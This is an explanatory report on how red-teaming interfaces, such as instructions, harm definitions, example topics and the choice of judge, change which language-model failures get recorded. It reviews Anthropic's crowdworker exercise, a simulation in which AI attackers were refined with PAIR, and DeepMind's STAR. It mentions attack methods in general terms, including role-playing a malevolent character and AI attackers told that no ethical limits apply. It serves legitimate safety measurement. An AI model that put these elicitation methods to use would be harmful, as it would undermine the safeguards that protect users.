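# How interface design shapes what human red-teamers find in language models

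## How a red-teaming session turns model behaviour into recorded failures

Red-teaming is the practice of probing an AI system to make it produce harmful or unwanted behaviour, so that people can record the failures and try to fix them. The practice began outside AI, and *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) describes its origin as a strategic exercise in adversarial thinking rather than a technical protocol. A red-teamer usually attacks a language model, a program that writes text in reply to text, by typing messages to it. The aim may be to draw out an insult, help with a crime or dangerous medical advice. Other AI systems now carry out many of these attacks, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the state of the art as a mix of automated and manual attacks.

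The *target model* is the model under attack. An *attempt* is one conversation or prompt in which a red-teamer tries to cause a failure, and the *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that a human or automated judge counts as causing a failure. The *interface*, or *tool*, includes the software and everything else the red-teamer sees, fills in or earns rewards through during the task, including the instructions and scoring rules.

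To show why a red team's tools matter, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compares red-teaming to a bank hiring people to break into its own vault. If the bank is worried about burglars, it gives the team lockpicks and rope. If it is worried about someone persuading an employee to open the door, it gives the team personnel files. Lockpicks don't help with persuasion and may even give the team away. So if a team with lockpicks can't open the vault, the bank has decent evidence that the vault is safe from burglars, but almost none that its employees would resist persuasion.

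NIST, the US standards institute, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in its glossary as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. This definition reasonably places the flaws in the system, but an exercise produces records of failures, and a failure is recorded only if someone tries the right input, the model fails, the person notices, and a judge agrees that it failed.

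### One session, from the worker's side

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had 324 US crowdworkers attack its early chat assistants between November 2021 and June 2022. Crowdworkers take small paid tasks through an online platform, in this case mostly Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The models are long obsolete, but the exercise is still unusually well documented, with the instructions, the screens and 38,961 attempts all public. By contrast, some reports mention red-teaming without describing the instructions at all, according to a review of 228 red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026).

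The worker first read a warning about upsetting material and advice to stay within their own tolerance for it. The instructions then set a very broad goal, to "make the AI behave badly" by getting it to say obnoxious, offensive and harmful things. They encouraged creativity and open questions on sensitive subjects, and discouraged fishing for obvious swear words. They also gave four example topics and invited workers to make up others. The examples were asking for the assistant's view of people from different cultures, having an ordinary chat that drifts somewhere inappropriate, asking for help with something illegal, and drawing out offensive views without asking for them directly. Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined because they considered it a complex and subjective concept, and let the workers decide what it meant.

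Before the conversation started, the worker had to write a short description of the planned attack. The researchers added this step to encourage inventive attempts that stuck to a single topic.

After each message, the screen showed two replies from the model, and the worker picked the more harmful one. Seeing two replies gave the worker an extra chance per turn to catch a failure. The choices also gave Anthropic thousands of paired replies marked by which was worse, and the company used these to train a second model that scores text for harmlessness. The interface prompted workers for four turns but set no strict limit, and most conversations lasted one to four.

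At the end of each conversation, the worker rated their own success from 0 ("not successful") to 4 ("very successful"). A task consisted of five conversations, typically on five different topics, and paid Mechanical Turk workers between $7.50 and $9.50. They could then take another task.

Workers did not know which model they were talking to. Ganguli and colleagues assigned them at random to one of four kinds, each in three sizes:

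- a plain language model with a single example conversation to imitate;
- the same sort of model with fourteen examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour;
- a version that wrote sixteen replies and showed the worker only the two that scored as least harmful;
- a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kind of reply that people prefer.

Random assignment makes the comparison between these models reasonably clean, because the same crowd attacked all of them through the same screens. It does not show how different screens would have changed the findings, and Anthropic had no second interface to compare. Anthropic kept revising its interface to protect the workers, but the data published for each attempt do not identify the version used. They consist of the transcript, the written plan, the self-rating, automated scores for the transcript and the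 plan, the model's type and size, an anonymous worker number and the platform, plus topic tags for a small sample.

Counting failures also requires choosing a cutoff on the rating scale, because the data has no field called "failure". When the researchers later had three reviewers re-rate 1,000 of the transcripts, one version of their analysis counted only ratings of 3 or 4 as successful attacks. A cutoff of 2 would have produced more failures from the same conversations.

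### Five factors between the model and the count

A simple model helps to keep these steps apart. For any type of failure, call it *k*:

**recorded failures of type k = N × a × p × r × j**

- *N* is the number of attempts.
- *a* is the share of attempts aimed at *k*.
- *p* is the chance that the target model fails when somebody aims at *k*.
- *r* is the chance that the red-teamer notices the failure and reports it.
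- *j* is the chance that a judge accepts the report.

Each factor applies only to what remains after the earlier factors, so if any factor is zero, the whole count is zero. Only *p* depends mainly on the model. The 2022 exercise illustrates each of the other factors and also gives a reason to be careful about *p*.

Anthropic had trained its models partly on Python code, so harmful programming was a plausible weakness, but Ganguli and colleagues observed no attacks of this kind. One possible explanation is that none of the four example topics given to workers mentioned code. The researchers acknowledged that they could have told workers such attacks were welcome, but they did not want to narrow people's creativity. Nobody tested whether one more line of instructions would have changed the result. The researchers also thought the crowd might have included too few people with the right expertise.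 In either case, the absence of such attacks doesn't show how the models would have responded to them.

*r* is less reliable when the red-teamer cannot judge the answer. Some workers asked for instructions that only someone with knowledge of weapons or chemistry could evaluate, and the researchers did not know whether those workers had that knowledge. A person who cannot tell correct instructions from plausible but wrong ones will miss some real failures and report some false ones.

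The choice of judge, which sets *j*, changed one of the main conclusions of the study by Ganguli and colleagues. They found no clear trend with model size when they used the workers' self-ratings, but by the automated harmlessness score, models trained with human feedback became harder to break as they grew. Human reviewers did not resolve the difference, because their agreement on what counted as a successful attack was only poor to fair. Much of today's software uses AI as the judge. When CSET examined 18 tools that can run tests directly on a target model, more than half used AI to score the replies, and none explicitly provided for human scoring.

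The failure rate, *p*, depends partly on how people question the model. While probing the models informally, Anthropic's researchers got offensive output from the model trained with human feedback by asking it to play a malevolent character. They reported that the crowdworkers' data did not contain this type of attack. The same model therefore had one failure rate for people who thought of role-play and presumably a lower one for people who didn't. Anything in the interface that steers people towards one way of asking, such as a hint or a ban on crude wording, changes *p* as well as *a*.

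*N* depends on what the tool counts as one attempt. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a comparison of two automated attack methods in which one method got a single reply per request and the other got 392. A request with a 1% chance of success per reply has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 replies. If the tool records all 392 replies as one attempt, the attack success rate looks much higher even though the model is no weaker.

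### An invented example

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 attempts against one model and cares about two kinds of failure, insults and medical errors. The numbers here are invented. The model insults people in 5% of the attempts to elicit an insult and makes a medical error in 20% of the attempts to elicit one.

Design A gives insults as an example topic. Red-teamers follow this example in 40% of attempts, while 2% of attempts are about medicine. They recognise most insults (*r* = 0.9) but only half of the medical errors. Design B assigns 20% of attempts to each topic and adds a medical checklist, which raises the share of medical errors they recognise to 80%. This illustration ignores the remaining attempts in both designs, which go to other topics.

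| | Attempts aimed at it (N × a) | p | r | j | Recorded failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design A, insults | 400 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 16.2 |
| Design A, medical errors | 20 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Design B, insults | 200 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| Design B, medical errors | 200 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 25.6 |

After Design A, the developer would conclude that insults are about ten times as big a problem as medical errors. After Design B, medical errors outnumber insults three to one, even though the model is identical. The count of medical errors rises sixteenfold, with a factor of ten because red-teamers targeted them more often and a factor of 1.6 because of the checklist. This is a *tool effect*, a difference in recorded failures that the interface causes when the target model and the red-teamers are the same.

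Dividing by the number of attempts solves only part of the problem, because it removes the influence of *a* but not of *r* and *j*. The success rate for insults is then about 4% in both designs, but the rate for medical errors is 8% in Design A and 12.8% in Design B, against a true rate of 20%. An overall rate pooled across the two topics is worse, doubling from 4.2% in Design A to 8.4% in Design B with no change in the model.

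A further problem is that Design A makes only 20 medical attempts, each with an 8% chance of ending up as a recorded failure. If the attempts are independent, there is a nearly one in five chance that the exercise records no medical errors, which a hurried reader could mistake for good news. Design A lacks *coverage*, meaning how much of the range of possible failures an exercise has probed. Feffer and colleagues argue that coverage is more a design decision than a discovery, and that an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms that participants were never asked to look for. The invented numbers suggest that this applies almost as much to harms they were asked to look for only in passing.

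The five factors leave some things out. A red-teamer who is after an insult may stumble on a medical error, and the formula has no place for that. More seriously, it counts only genuine failures, while real records also contain false ones. Chouldechova and colleagues give the fuller expression for a judge who sees every reply:

**expected attack success rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)**

Here α is the true share of attempts that produce a failure, TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of real failures that the judge accepts, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of harmless replies that the judge wrongly accepts. The factor *j* corresponds to TPR and does not account for FPR, which can matter a good deal when failures are rare. In Design A, 380 of the 400 insult attempts end without an insult. If 2% of those were mistakenly reported and accepted, they would add 7.6 false entries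 to the 16.2 real ones.

Judging errors can also differ from one model to the next, so random assignment does not guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. The judge overcounts failures for one system and undercounts them for the other, so the measured attack success rates are 60% and 46%.

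### What survey researchers already know

Survey researchers have long studied a similar problem. A *mode effect* is a change in survey answers caused by how the question reaches people (through an interviewer, by telephone, on the web) and not by what they think. A *framing effect* is a change in responses caused by how a task or question is presented. Feffer and colleagues take this term from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman.

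Pew Research Center's *From Telephone to the Web* shows how to measure the effect of an interface on people's answers. In the summer of 2014, Pew randomly assigned 3,003 members of its survey panel to answer 60 questions either by telephone or online. The two groups' answers differed by 5.5 percentage points on average, with differences ranging from 0 to 18 points. On the telephone, 62% said they were very satisfied with their family life, compared with 44% on the web. Because the assignment was random, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to happier families in the telephone group.

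This experiment randomly assigned the same kind of people, doing the same underlying job, to different versions of the tool, which the 2022 exercise did not do. Few such experiments study red-teaming itself. Feffer and colleagues found little earlier work on how framing affects crowdworkers who attack AI systems. Their own experiment varied the instructions given to an AI attacker, and they say it cannot replace research on people. That leaves three kinds of evidence, of unequal weight: experiments on human red-teamers, experiments on people doing similar tasks, and simulations with AI attackers.

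But Pew's 5.5 points is a poor guide to the size of tool effects in red-teaming, which could well be larger. A person asked about family life in a survey already has a family life to report on, and the telephone affects how they report it, which in the five-factor model is mostly a matter of *r*. A red-teamer has to find something to report, with half an hour or so, an open-ended goal and whatever ideas the screen suggests. The tool therefore also influences *a*, which has no real equivalent in a fixed questionnaire.

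## Instructions and definitions of harm

Instructions are the most direct way for a tool to influence *a*, the share of attempts aimed at each kind of failure. In a 2021 exercise, Meta asked crowdworkers to get "offensive language" out of a chatbot. It defined three kinds (hate speech, personal attacks and profanity), told workers to avoid clearly offensive wording of their own, and capped each message at 30 words. A year later, Anthropic gave broader instructions, suggesting that red-teamers ask for help with a crime but discouraging them from trying to elicit swear words. A chatbot that swore readily would have looked bad in Meta's exercise but might have looked fine in Anthropic's, and the reverse is true of one that politely explained how to rob a bank.

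A definition of harm also gives the red-teamer a standard for deciding whether a reply is worth reporting, so it can change *r* as well as *a*. It is less clear where these definitions come from. Few of the 15 red-teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) reported using research on users to define or limit the harms they looked for. Red-teaming often started after a product existed and shortly before its release, which left little time for such research. One participant's team included ordinary users, but that seems to have been unusual. Without such research, an organisation will tend to ask red-teamers to look for the harms it already has in mind.

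### What instructions contain

Feffer and colleagues reviewed 38 exercises with human attackers and 190 automated methods. They started from earlier surveys, searched four research databases and followed citations until they stopped finding new work. They left out fixed jailbreak texts and attacks that operate on a model's internals, because these have no instructions to analyse. Three of the researchers then coded the instructions and settled on thirteen dimensions along which they vary.

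Four of these dimensions concern the text itself: how narrowly it names a risk area, how long it is, whether it gives examples, and whether it defines harm. The other nine concern the exercise around it:

- the expertise that participants need;
- the system under attack and how participants reach it;
- what participants may and may not do;
- whether they attack, judge or do both;
- how the organisers evaluate success;
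- the required format for reports;
- limits on time and other resources;
- whether participants work at the same time;
- the incentives.

Most of these properties vary widely. Instructions range from a single line to more than five hundred words, and human exercises last from thirty minutes to two weeks. Feffer and colleagues point out that two exercises could test the same system for the same class of harm and share almost no instruction properties.

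The review also found that people and AI attackers get different kinds of instructions. People usually get a goal, perhaps some suggested topics, and rules about what not to do. AI attackers usually get a role to play, and often a statement that no ethical or legal limits apply to them. The review could only cover published instructions, and some organisations withhold theirs to prevent misuse. In-person exercises may also have included spoken clarifications that were left out of the final report.

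### A simulation with 45 sets of instructions

To test whether such differences matter, Feffer and colleagues took five real sets of instructions written for people and used them as templates, which an AI model rewrote to target different harms. Two were the Anthropic and Meta instructions described above. The others came from a stereotype study at the Korean university KAIST, a computer security test associated with the company Gray Swan, and a public competition to break AI agents associated with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

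Each rewrite named a harm from one of three domains (autonomy, physical harm or psychological harm) at one of three levels of specificity. In the physical domain, the low level was physical harm, the medium level was loss of life, and the high level added instructions for making a particular poison. Five templates, three domains and three levels give 45 instruction sets.

GLM-4.7-Flash, a small model with openly available weights, did the rewriting and also acted as the attacker, writing 100 attack prompts for each instruction set. These prompts didn't work as written, so the researchers refined them with PAIR, an automated method in which the attacker repeatedly revises a prompt based on the target's replies. They ran 22,500 attacks against five open-weight models, and 20,812 gave usable results. Another AI model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored every reply from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more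 counted as a success. The attacker, the refinement method and the judge stayed the same throughout.

The attack success rates, in per cent, were:

| Instructions | Autonomy | Physical | Psychological | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low specificity | 19.2 | 14.6 | 20.7 | 18.3 |
| Medium specificity | 18.9 | 13.1 | 16.0 | 16.1 |
| High specificity | 15.3 | 12.5 | 22.7 | 17.3 |
| Short | 16.9 | 10.9 | 24.3 | 18.0 |
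| Medium length | 15.9 | 13.3 | 15.1 | 14.9 |
| Long | 19.9 | 15.7 | 23.2 | 19.2 |
| With examples | 25.3 | 18.4 | 20.7 | 21.7 |
| Without examples | 12.9 | 10.4 | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| With harm definitions | 15.8 | 13.8 | 15.5 | 15.1 |
| Without harm definitions | 19.2 | 13.3 | 22.6 | 18.7 |

Overall, attacks succeeded most often with the vaguest instructions and least often at the middle level of specificity, but the rise from the middle level to the most specific one comes entirely from psychological harm. The pattern also varies between models. On GLM-5.2, a larger model, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named only physical harm, and about 5% of the time when they named loss of life or the poison. The researchers' explanation is that naming a dangerous target triggers refusals. In the autonomy domain, they suggest that narrow instructions restrict the attacker's search,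 but this explanation has less support because success fell steadily with specificity on only two of the five models. On the other three, attacks succeeded most often at the middle level.

They suggest that short instructions leave the attacker free to use its existing knowledge, long ones supply material for a convincing pretext, and medium-length ones restrict the attacker without helping it much. They also suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to copy, whereas a formal definition may trigger a safety refusal. If the attacker is what refuses, this effect might not occur in people, because crowdworkers have no trained reflex to stop working when they read a definition of hate speech.

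The researchers then fitted a statistical model that predicts success from the four instruction properties and gives each domain, template and target model its own baseline. All four properties were statistically significant. A typical difference in baseline (one standard deviation) multiplied the odds of success by 1.31 for the target model, 1.24 for the risk domain and 1.16 for the template. If an average attack succeeds 17% of the time, these shifts would raise the rate to about 21%, 20% and 19% respectively. Feffer and colleagues conclude that the focus of an exercise matters nearly as much as the model under test.

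### How much the simulation supports

The attackers were all AI models, which matters more than usual here because they often wrote irrelevant prompts. The published starting prompts for autonomy harm include a request to explain climate change, a request for a coffee-shop logo and two identical complaints about feeling down. Paid human red-teamers also write odd prompts, but probably not these. None of these prompts is aimed at the harm in the instructions, yet they all count as attempts. The success rate therefore mixes *a* with *p*, and a template could score badly just because a small model followed it poorly. Chouldechova and colleagues found a related problem in a published set of jailbreak prompts. Of ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities, they judged that complying with one would clearly violate the relevant policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless.

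A more basic weakness in the evidence on examples and definitions is that neither varied within a template, so there are only five independent cases. The Anthropic and UK AISI templates had examples, and the Meta and UK AISI templates had definitions. On the published averages, attacks based on the two templates with examples succeeded 21.7% of the time, and attacks based on the two with definitions succeeded 15.1% of the time. Because the UK AISI template is in both groups, this 6.6-point gap implies that attacks based on Anthropic's template had a success rate about 13 points higher than those based on Meta's, if each template supplied about the same number of usable attacks.

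Any advantage of Anthropic's text over Meta's would therefore appear twice in the results, as a benefit of examples and as a drawback of definitions. A published rewrite of Meta's template keeps its 30-word cap and its ban on blunt wording, and either could also explain such an advantage by producing weaker attacks. The Gray Swan template, which has neither examples nor definitions, comes from a test of computer systems, and some of the resulting prompts are requests for a chatbot to analyse network traffic.

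The labels are also unreliable. The program that produced the 45 sets included a definition of the target harm in every rewrite request, even for templates the researchers labelled as having no definition. One published rewrite of Anthropic's text plainly defines the misuse of intellectual property, although its template is labelled as having no definition. At the high level of specificity, every request also included a specific example. So the comparison is probably between different amounts and styles of definition, and it can't show what happens when a red-teamer gets none.

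Feffer and colleagues concede that their evidence on length, examples and definitions is observational, and that the templates with definitions may just happen to be the less effective ones. They also consider one attacker, one judge and three domains a narrow base, and treat success rates as a rough guide to where results differ. Because language models are so sensitive to wording, they thought it almost certain that instructions would have some effect. They were more interested in how large the effect is and which properties cause it, but the evidence is weakest on those questions.

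Length varies much less within templates than between them. The KAIST template has 73 words and the UK AISI template has 373. To illustrate the effect of length, the researchers use short, medium and long texts rewritten from three different templates. Long instructions did slightly better than short ones in the raw averages, but short ones did better once the statistical model adjusted for the other variables. Because the direction of the result changed, it is a poor basis for advice about how much to write.

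A further question is how much information 20,812 attacks really contain. Attacks that come from the same instruction set share its wording and its quirks, so they resemble each other more than attacks from different sets do. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) makes the general point that treating grouped results as independent gives misleading standard errors. The usual way to express the loss is the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) gives in this form:

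**design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)**

Here *n* is the average size of a group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the number of independent observations that would carry the same information. With 45 instruction sets, *n* is about 462. Even if ρ were 0.01, the design effect would be 5.6, and the 20,812 attacks would be equivalent to about 3,700 independent ones. If ρ were 0.05, they would be equivalent to fewer than 900.

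The statistical model addresses part of this problem with separate baselines for templates, domains and targets. But it has no baseline for the instruction set, which is what varies in length and specificity. A rough check is to divide the published test statistics by the design effect. At ρ = 0.01, the effect of length is still clearly significant, but the effect of specificity no longer is (*p* is about 0.10). At ρ = 0.05, even the effect of length is only just significant. These values of ρ are illustrative, since the paper doesn't report one. The researchers have the data to settle this and could do so by adding a baseline for each instruction set.

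The templates are a harder case because there are only five, and a better formula won't make up for having so few. *GYROval* cites a standard minimum of roughly 50 groups for the usual statistical corrections, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that such corrections can fail on small clustered tests.

The results for specificity and domain are stronger in one respect because they come from deliberate manipulation, but it is less clear what the researchers manipulated. In the autonomy domain, the low level of specificity concerns people's ability to make their own decisions, the medium level concerns copyright and other intellectual property, and the high level is a request for a long passage from a particular novel. These levels differ in the type of harm as well as in specificity. Each domain also has only one example at each level, so a drop in success might only mean that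 the chosen example was hard.

The same applies to the 1.24 for risk domain. Part of that figure must come from the models themselves, because some harms are easier to elicit than others. Feffer and colleagues suggest that safety training for open models concentrates on physical harm, where success was lowest. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the mix of attack goals as part of what a success rate measures, so two exercises with different goals measure different things. Developers should know that changing the domain can greatly alter what an exercise records, but this isn't a framing effect, because the task itself changes and not just its wording.

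### Do instructions matter as much as the model?

The four instruction properties have a marginal R² of .062, meaning that they account for about 6% of the variation in whether an attack succeeds. Adding the target, domain and template raises this to 10%. Both figures are small, but single yes-or-no outcomes are hard to predict, and the standard formula includes a large fixed allowance for chance. None of these factors helps much in predicting whether a particular attack will work, but the low R² doesn't show that instructions matter less than the target model, which accounts for only about 2% on the same scale.

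Feffer and colleagues offer another comparison to support their claim that instructions matter nearly as much as the target. The variance of the statistical model's predictions is .243 when it includes the effects of template and domain, and .293 when it includes the effect of the target. This comparison is misleading because the four instruction properties contribute .228 to both figures. The target adds .065 to that, and the template and domain together add .015.

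The choice of targets matters far more. In a replication, the researchers added an unnamed proprietary frontier model as a sixth target. All four instruction properties kept the direction of their effects, although the evidence on definitions became borderline (*p* = .050). This agreement isn't surprising, since most of the data were the same as before. But the variance between targets rose from .074 to 3.035, which raises the target model's figure on the odds scale from 1.31 to about 5.7. In the original comparison, the effect of instructions was close in size to that of the target model largely because the five open models were about equally easy to break. In an analysis of the frontier model alone, length, the strongest predictor in the main experiment, had no significant effect (*p* = .328).

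In the other half of the replication, a version of the frontier model wrote a new group of 45 instruction sets and carried out the attacks itself. Its success rates were consistently higher. Specificity and length again had significant effects. Examples (*p* = .083) and definitions (*p* = .182) did not, until the researchers removed the separate baseline for each template, after which both were significant at *p* < .001. They removed the baselines because, with only five templates, these overlap so heavily with examples and definitions that the statistical model struggles to separate their effects. The overlap is real, but it is also a reason to doubt the finding, because without the baselines the analysis treats thousands of attacks from five templates as if they were independent evidence about examples and definitions.

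The simulation is still good evidence that an AI attacker's results depend on the text it starts from. This supports the researchers' most practical recommendation, which is to publish the instructions along with the success rate, or at least describe them along the thirteen dimensions. It doesn't support advice such as leaving out definitions, and it shows little about coverage, since the main analysis counts successes and doesn't measure how widely the attacks ranged.

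### Giving each red-teamer a target

Evidence about where people's attempts go comes from an exercise that Google DeepMind ran in January 2024. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, describe how they generated separate instructions for each conversation instead of giving everyone the same broad goal. More than 200 red-teamers held 8,360 conversations with a proprietary model. The instructions had up to five parts:

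- a rule from the company's content policy to make the model break;
- how aggressive to be (low, medium or high);
- a use case to imitate, such as looking up information or seeking entertainment;
- a topic, which the red-teamer chose before starting;
- for rules about hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group to target.

Software picked the group at random from a list of race and gender labels and combinations of the two. In the five-factor model, the developer thus sets *a* in advance instead of leaving it to the crowd. Red-teamers still chose the topic, the wording and when to stop.

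Weidinger and colleagues compared the results with those of two exercises that were more open-ended: Anthropic's, and a three-day public contest at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, where people attacked eight models. The researchers sampled up to 4,000 conversations from each exercise, mapped them so that similar conversations lay close together, and divided the map into twenty clusters. The clusters below show how much the contents differed.

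| Share of sampled conversations | STAR | Anthropic | DEF CON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race bias | 25% | 4% | 1% |
| Racism | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Medicine and wellness | 14% | 4% | 4% |
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 1% | 21% | 1% |
| Personal and financial data | 0.2% | 3% | 13% |

STAR's three largest clusters are the first three in the table, and they match its instructions. The researchers also concluded from looking at the map that STAR had comparably broad coverage and low clustering, even though its instructions were more specific. The published counts support this less strongly. The three largest clusters hold 56% of STAR's conversations, 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of DEF CON's, so DEF CON was the most spread out by this measure. The measure is crude because cluster sizes depend on where the algorithm draws boundaries, and some of DEF CON's breadth comes from conversations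 about mathematics. Still, STAR's advantage seems to be control over what red-teamers target, and there is little sign that its coverage was broader.

The researchers also argue that the open-ended exercises concentrated on topics that nobody had described as key targets, especially malicious use. This isn't quite right for Anthropic, whose example topics included help with a crime. The two clusters for crime and malicious requests hold 36% of its sampled conversations, so its workers seem to have followed the instructions they were given, even though the exercise was open-ended.

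We can't tell from this evidence how large the tool's effect is. The three exercises used different people and models, and the map is based on whole conversations, so a model's style of reply can affect where a conversation appears on it. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge this last problem. A proper test would randomly assign red-teamers from one pool to STAR's instructions or Anthropic's and have them all attack the same model.

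STAR itself provides better evidence of what assigned targets can do. Attempts were spread fairly evenly across the demographic groups, except for a few groups for which the researchers couldn't recruit enough people (STAR matched some participants to the groups under attack). The even spread gave the researchers enough data to compare combinations of race and gender. Neither race nor gender alone made a significant difference to how often the model produced hate speech or stereotypes, but including their combinations improved the statistical fit (*p* = .004 for hate speech and .016 for stereotypes). Further exploration suggested that the model did worse on some groups of non-white women. A crowd given open-ended instructions would probably have made too few attempts against most of these combinations to reveal such a pattern.

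Because of this control, the exercise can miss whatever the developer leaves off the list. Weidinger and colleagues also included conversations that real users had flagged because the model behaved badly. About 30% of these were in a cluster about advice and recommendations, which held roughly 1% of STAR's conversations and an even smaller share of Anthropic's. Users don't flag everything, and not every flag marks a serious harm, but one would expect such a gap if few red teams use research on users to decide what to look for. Adding parts to the instructions would help only up to a point, because people have to keep all of them in mind, and the researchers stopped at five.

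### Experiments on clearer instructions

Experiments on other kinds of work can test the effect of wording more directly, and the closest to red-teaming are probably those on creativity. Feffer and colleagues cite a 1957 study in which people gave more creative responses when the instructions told them to be creative. Anthropic's instructions to red-teamers did the same. Later studies found that the effect varied between tasks and depended on the rest of the instructions. It would be reasonable to expect a similar effect in red-teaming, but these studies can't show how large it would be or whether more creative attempts would find more failures.

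Crowdwork experiments usually involve tasks with a right answer. In *Confusing the Crowd*, Wu and Quinn (2017) had workers on Mechanical Turk extract information from a picture and enter it according to certain rules. Wu and Quinn wrote eight versions of the instructions. One deliberately broke seven common guidelines for writing such tasks, and each of the others followed just one guideline, such as using bullet points, giving examples, naming the tools to use or explaining when the requester would reject the work. Fifteen people completed each version.

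No version of the instructions differed significantly from the worst-written one in accuracy, time taken or enjoyment. This is weak evidence that clarity doesn't matter, because with so few people per version, a difference in accuracy had to exceed 32 percentage points to be significant. The version that named the tools came close, at 30 points. Some of the better-written versions differed significantly from each other. Many workers forgot to shorten a web address, and instructions that named a tool or gave an example helped with that step. Naming the tools gave accuracy 50 points higher than making each question answerable on its own, which didn't address that mistake.

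The clearest effect was that explaining the grounds for accepting or rejecting work cut the share of workers who took the task after seeing it by 45 percentage points. Wu and Quinn suspect that length was the reason, since the version with this explanation had 199 words and the others averaged about 91. They also examined 135 real tasks on the platform and found that 77% of those to which the guideline applied did not explain these grounds.

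For red-teaming, this suggests that a long definition of harm may put off some crowdworkers. Those who remain may differ from the people who would have accepted a shorter task, and may find different failures. Two versions of the instructions could then produce different results without changing how any individual red-teams. An experiment to measure a tool's effect should therefore assign people to a version after they have agreed to take part, and track who drops out. The accuracy results are less useful here, because a worker who shortens a web address is following a known procedure, whereas a red-teamer is looking for something the instructions' author may never have thought of.

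Trial runs also appear to help. In a field experiment, *Prototype Tasks* (2017) had designers of crowdwork tasks first release a few samples, collect feedback from workers and revise the design. The revised tasks produced better work than the originals. The same method would suit red-teaming instructions. Workers could point out confusing sentences but not harms that the instructions never led them to consider, so the organisers would also have to compare the trial attempts with the harms they wanted to cover.

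## Example topics, hint cards and AI-written suggestions

Red-teamers with an open-ended goal have to think of their own attacks, and many tools help them do this. The instructions may list example topics, a card may describe a few types of attack, or a button may produce a prompt from another AI model. Such help can draw attempts towards whatever it shows and away from everything else, but it can also give people ideas they wouldn't have had alone. Either way, it changes *a*, the share of attempts aimed at each kind of failure. Help with wording an attack can also change *p*, the chance that the model fails.

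### What a list does to survey answers

Survey researchers have measured how a list of options affects people's answers by asking the same question with and without one. In a 1987 experiment, Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. One group answered in their own words. The other got a list of four problems that people rarely volunteer: the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalized abortion and pollution. Only 2.4% of the first group named any of the four, but 60% of the second group chose one of them, even though the question explicitly allowed other answers.

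Listing more obvious answers has a smaller but still large effect. Pew Research Center (2025), in its guide to writing survey questions, describes a poll after the 2008 US presidential election that asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. When the question was open, 35% said the economy, compared with 58% when the economy was one of five options. Answers that weren't on the list came from 43% of people who answered the open question and 8% of those who heard the list.

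In both experiments people could go beyond the list, but most chose something on it. Anthropic's 2022 instructions similarly gave red-teamers four example topics and invited them to make up others. If red-teamers behave like survey respondents, the invitation probably had less effect than Anthropic hoped, and it is less surprising that nobody tried to get harmful code. But Anthropic's workers held five conversations per task, so they could turn to their own ideas after using up the examples, whereas a survey respondent gives only one answer. The survey figures may therefore overstate how much a list influences red-teamers.

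The description of each option matters too. In January 2002, Pew Research Center asked half of a sample which should be President Bush's main focus, domestic or foreign policy, and 52% chose domestic policy while 34% chose foreign policy. The other half chose between domestic policy and "the war on terrorism", which is only one part of foreign policy. In that half, 33% chose domestic policy and 52% chose the war on terrorism. Likewise, a tool might attract more attempts by listing "wrong doses of common painkillers" than by listing the broader "medical errors".

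For a pollster, this is mostly a problem. People have opinions before the interview, and the open question seems to be a reasonable guide to them. Geer (1991) tested this experimentally in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* and found that, on balance, open answers do reflect people's important concerns. A red-team organiser is in a different position, because the failures people rarely think of may be the ones that most need testing. If a line of text can raise interest in a neglected subject from 2% to 60%, it is a very easy way to get that subject tested. But it also draws attention away from everything else. In Schuman and Scott's experiment, the share of people who gave any other answer, or none, fell from about 98% to 40%.

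Much therefore depends on who writes the list. Salganik's *Wiki surveys* describes an experiment by Schuman and Stanley Presser on what people most want in a job. The closed version offered five options, including high income and short working hours, but nearly 60% of the answers to the open version fell outside those five. Pew Research Center describes the usual remedy, which is to run a pilot with open questions and build the list from the most common answers. Effortmark's *Book review* (2011) of Schuman and Presser's work also advises starting with open questions and testing a lot.

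Using a pilot's most common responses as examples suits an opinion poll better than a red-teaming exercise. People will try the most common attacks anyway, so listing them would mainly reinforce the crowd's habits. An organiser could instead compare the pilot attempts with the harms that the exercise should cover, and list the harms that nobody tried to elicit.

Designers can also let participants add to the list. In a *wiki survey*, people see two ideas, choose the better one, and can add their own at any time. Salganik and Karen Levy ran one with the New York City Mayor's Office in 2010 to collect proposals for a greener city. The office supplied 25 ideas. Over about four months, 1,436 people voted and added 464 more, including eight of the ten that scored highest.

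Salganik takes this as a sign of how much a fixed list can miss. Participants' ideas would have filled most of the top ten even if they were no better on average, since they could outnumber the office's by up to 18 to one (the office didn't approve all of them). But the office would have missed the eight that made the top ten if it had only asked people to rank its own ideas. The 25 starting ideas also didn't stop people from thinking of others, perhaps because each person saw a random pair at a time rather than one fixed list.

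### Copying from examples

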